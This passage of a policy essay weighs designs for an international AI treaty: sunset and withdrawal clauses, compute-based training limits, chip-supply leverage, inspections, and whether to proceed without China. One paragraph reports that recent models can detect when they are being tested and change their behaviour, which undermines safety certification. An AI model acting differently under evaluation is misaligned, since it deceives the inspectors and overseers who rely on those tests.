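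Finke would therefore adopt the limit first and give a new organisation five years to propose the conditions for relaxing it. This lets governments act before they agree on what safety requires, but they may still disagree in year five. Finke would then let them end the agreement or extend it for two years. Since an extension also needs their agreement, a deadlock would favour expiry, much as it did with New START. A safer version would keep the limit in force until the parties agreed on how to lift it, although some states might then refuse to sign.

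### How much notice a departing state should give

Finke's four-month notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could leave before an outsider caught up. Scher and colleagues also have to guard against a member leaving to race ahead in AI development, which is a reason for a much longer notice period.

Suppose the departing state has one data centre with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. It also has a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), which take up about two terabytes.

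| Time | What the state could do |
|---|---|
| Half an hour | Copy the model over a 10-gigabit connection |
| 7 hours | Train a new model up to the 10²⁴ limit |
| 3 months | Train with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 300 times the limit |
| 1 year | Train with 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, 1,200 times the limit |

The three-month run would use about fifteen times as much compute as Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023. An open breach would be about as fast, so notice alone gives the other members little more than time to respond. Notice protects them only if inspectors stay and the chips stop working, or at least cannot train models, during the notice period.

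A notice period for withdrawal gives the other parties more protection when a weapon takes longer to build. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, no party could end the treaty before the close of 1936, and ending it required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, which released every party two years later. In 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the permitted size, which entered service in December 1941. Finke regards the naval treaty as a relative success, but would omit a withdrawal clause from an AI treaty if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. The other naval powers had years to respond to a new battleship, whereas members of an AI agency would have months at most to respond to a rival's training run.

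A treaty could have separate clauses for an outsider that is catching up and a member that wants to race ahead. If an outsider is catching up, the members could jointly raise the limit or act against the outsider, without anyone having to leave. A member that wants to leave on its own would have to give a year's notice and shut down its largest data centres at the start of that year.

The hard part is getting a powerful state to shut down its AI chips. Some researchers propose designing chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a signed permit from other members. A state could still leave the treaty, but most of its AI chips would become useless. Scher and colleagues warn that current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners get around such controls, so for now inspectors would have to be present or the chips would have to stay off.

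### What might keep a state from leaving

Belfield relies mainly on the chip supply. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the production of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chips are also hard to stockpile because better ones appear often, so a country that lost access would soon fall behind.

The threat of losing access to chips would put heavy pressure on most countries but much less on the United States and China, the two that matter most. The United States is home to the leading chip designers, and only its own allies could cut it off from Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. China is already under American export controls and is building its own supply. The draft treaty's ban on better chips would also weaken the threat, because a country's existing stock would stay competitive until it wore out.

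A departing state could also lose shared benefits, such as medical models or access to a joint laboratory's systems. Altman's forum would use access as a reward in this way. The threat of losing access would work only if the agency ran the models on its own servers, because a state with a copy could keep using it after leaving. Small countries would lose the most, since the United States and China can build their own models.

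An AI treaty could also impose duties that continue after a state leaves. American nuclear supply agreements usually let the United States demand its material back if the buyer tests a bomb or ends IAEA inspections. Similarly, the treaty could require a departing state to return chips it bought as a member and delete models it trained with the agency's help. Inspectors could count the returned chips but could never be sure that no copies of a model remained, so duties attached to hardware are much more useful.

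The draft treaty also allows what it calls Protective Actions. If there is credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence, members could seize its chips, sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly makes the deterrent clearer. The threat might deter a small state, but an attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war, so both governments would have good reason to doubt it. Fear of attack could also make states hide their chips, much as Iran now cites military threats when it refuses inspections.

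### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Critics of an IAEA for AI argue that AI is too different from uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium and trace where it came from, while a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. AI has uses in almost every industry, private companies develop it, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Sophia Hatz found all these objections when she reviewed 43 works for *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that a body like the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

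Belfield replies that making a frontier model is a very physical process. He expects that by 2030 the largest training run could require tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. In one respect, the chips are a better target for controls than uranium, because many steps in making them depend on three companies or fewer, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so inspectors could leave nearly all computers alone.

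The reply is convincing for the largest training runs, but a strict limit would also ban much smaller ones. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes 1,600 H100s about a week and needs only around two megawatts, which many factories use. A limit high enough for violations to be obvious from the air might permit dangerous models, while a lower limit would require inspectors to find much smaller sites. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many locations, made huge data centres unnecessary.

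Controls on chips also do little about models that already exist. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using published models, though inspectors could prevent large-scale retraining. The NPT's drafters made an exception for the five states that already had nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that came too late would have to make a similar exception for existing models, but those models could spread much more easily than warheads.

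Private ownership is a weaker objection to inspections. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors. Chemical weapons inspectors also visit private factories in many countries. Companies do have secrets to protect, and American drug firms lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons. Belfield would therefore have inspectors look mainly at whether anyone has tampered with the chips, which reveals little about the training code. But inspectors enforcing a ban on better training methods, as in the draft treaty, would need to see the code and data.

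Inspecting an AI model also differs from weighing uranium, which has the same mass whether or not anyone is measuring it. Recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and access to all their internal numbers does not solve the problem, according to Rost (2026) in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. An agency could therefore verify with some confidence how many chips a company used, but it could be much less confident in certifying that the resulting model was safe. This favours agreements that limit compute over those, such as Altman's, that would depend on expert assessments of capability and risk.

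Hatz thinks the nuclear comparison is useful even where it fails, because it shows which policies will not transfer to AI and provides historical warnings. The most relevant warning is the Baruch Plan, the first attempt at international control of nuclear technology. The United States proposed in 1946 that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The NPT succeeded two decades later partly because both countries by then had large arsenals, could destroy each other, and wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

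### Whether to start without China

In arguing for OpenAI's idea, Lehane said that the United States should use its lead in AI to create the new body. This resembles the Baruch Plan, and China may see it as a reason to stay out. China has a rival proposal, a World AI Cooperation Organization, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends a system centred on the United Nations. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) see the two countries moving further apart.

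Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, citing hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger over export controls, and Western fear of espionage. A narrow coalition could start soon and would include most of the countries that make advanced chips. Delay would also leave more chips in more hands by the time inspectors arrive, and an inspectorate takes a long time to build. The IAEA did not agree on its model inspection agreement for NPT members until the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for coordination that leaders made at the UN in September but wanted practical measures to match the urgency.

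The case for waiting is strongest when the coalition would limit its own training. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. The United States would so have a strong reason to abandon a limit that did not bind China, possibly within the first year. Excluding China would also give China more reason to develop its own chips, which would weaken the coalition's best means of pressure.

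An AI coalition could begin part of its work before every major power joins, as happened with the nuclear test ban. That treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. Its preparatory organisation has nevertheless built more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. An AI coalition could likewise register chips, practise inspections in its own data centres and develop the tests that a formula would need, while leaving the limit itself until both powers join. Scher and colleagues also favour a staged approach, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

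Making the limit depend on both ratifications could delay it indefinitely, as happened with the test ban. The coalition could reduce that risk by publishing in advance what China would have to do to join and what it would get in return. Belfield noted in 2024 that American export controls cut China off from advanced chips, and that his proposed agreement would let it buy them again if inspectors found it compliant. China would then gain from inspections, but only if it believed that the United States would keep selling the chips. A president can loosen the controls without a new law, and a successor could tighten them again the same way.
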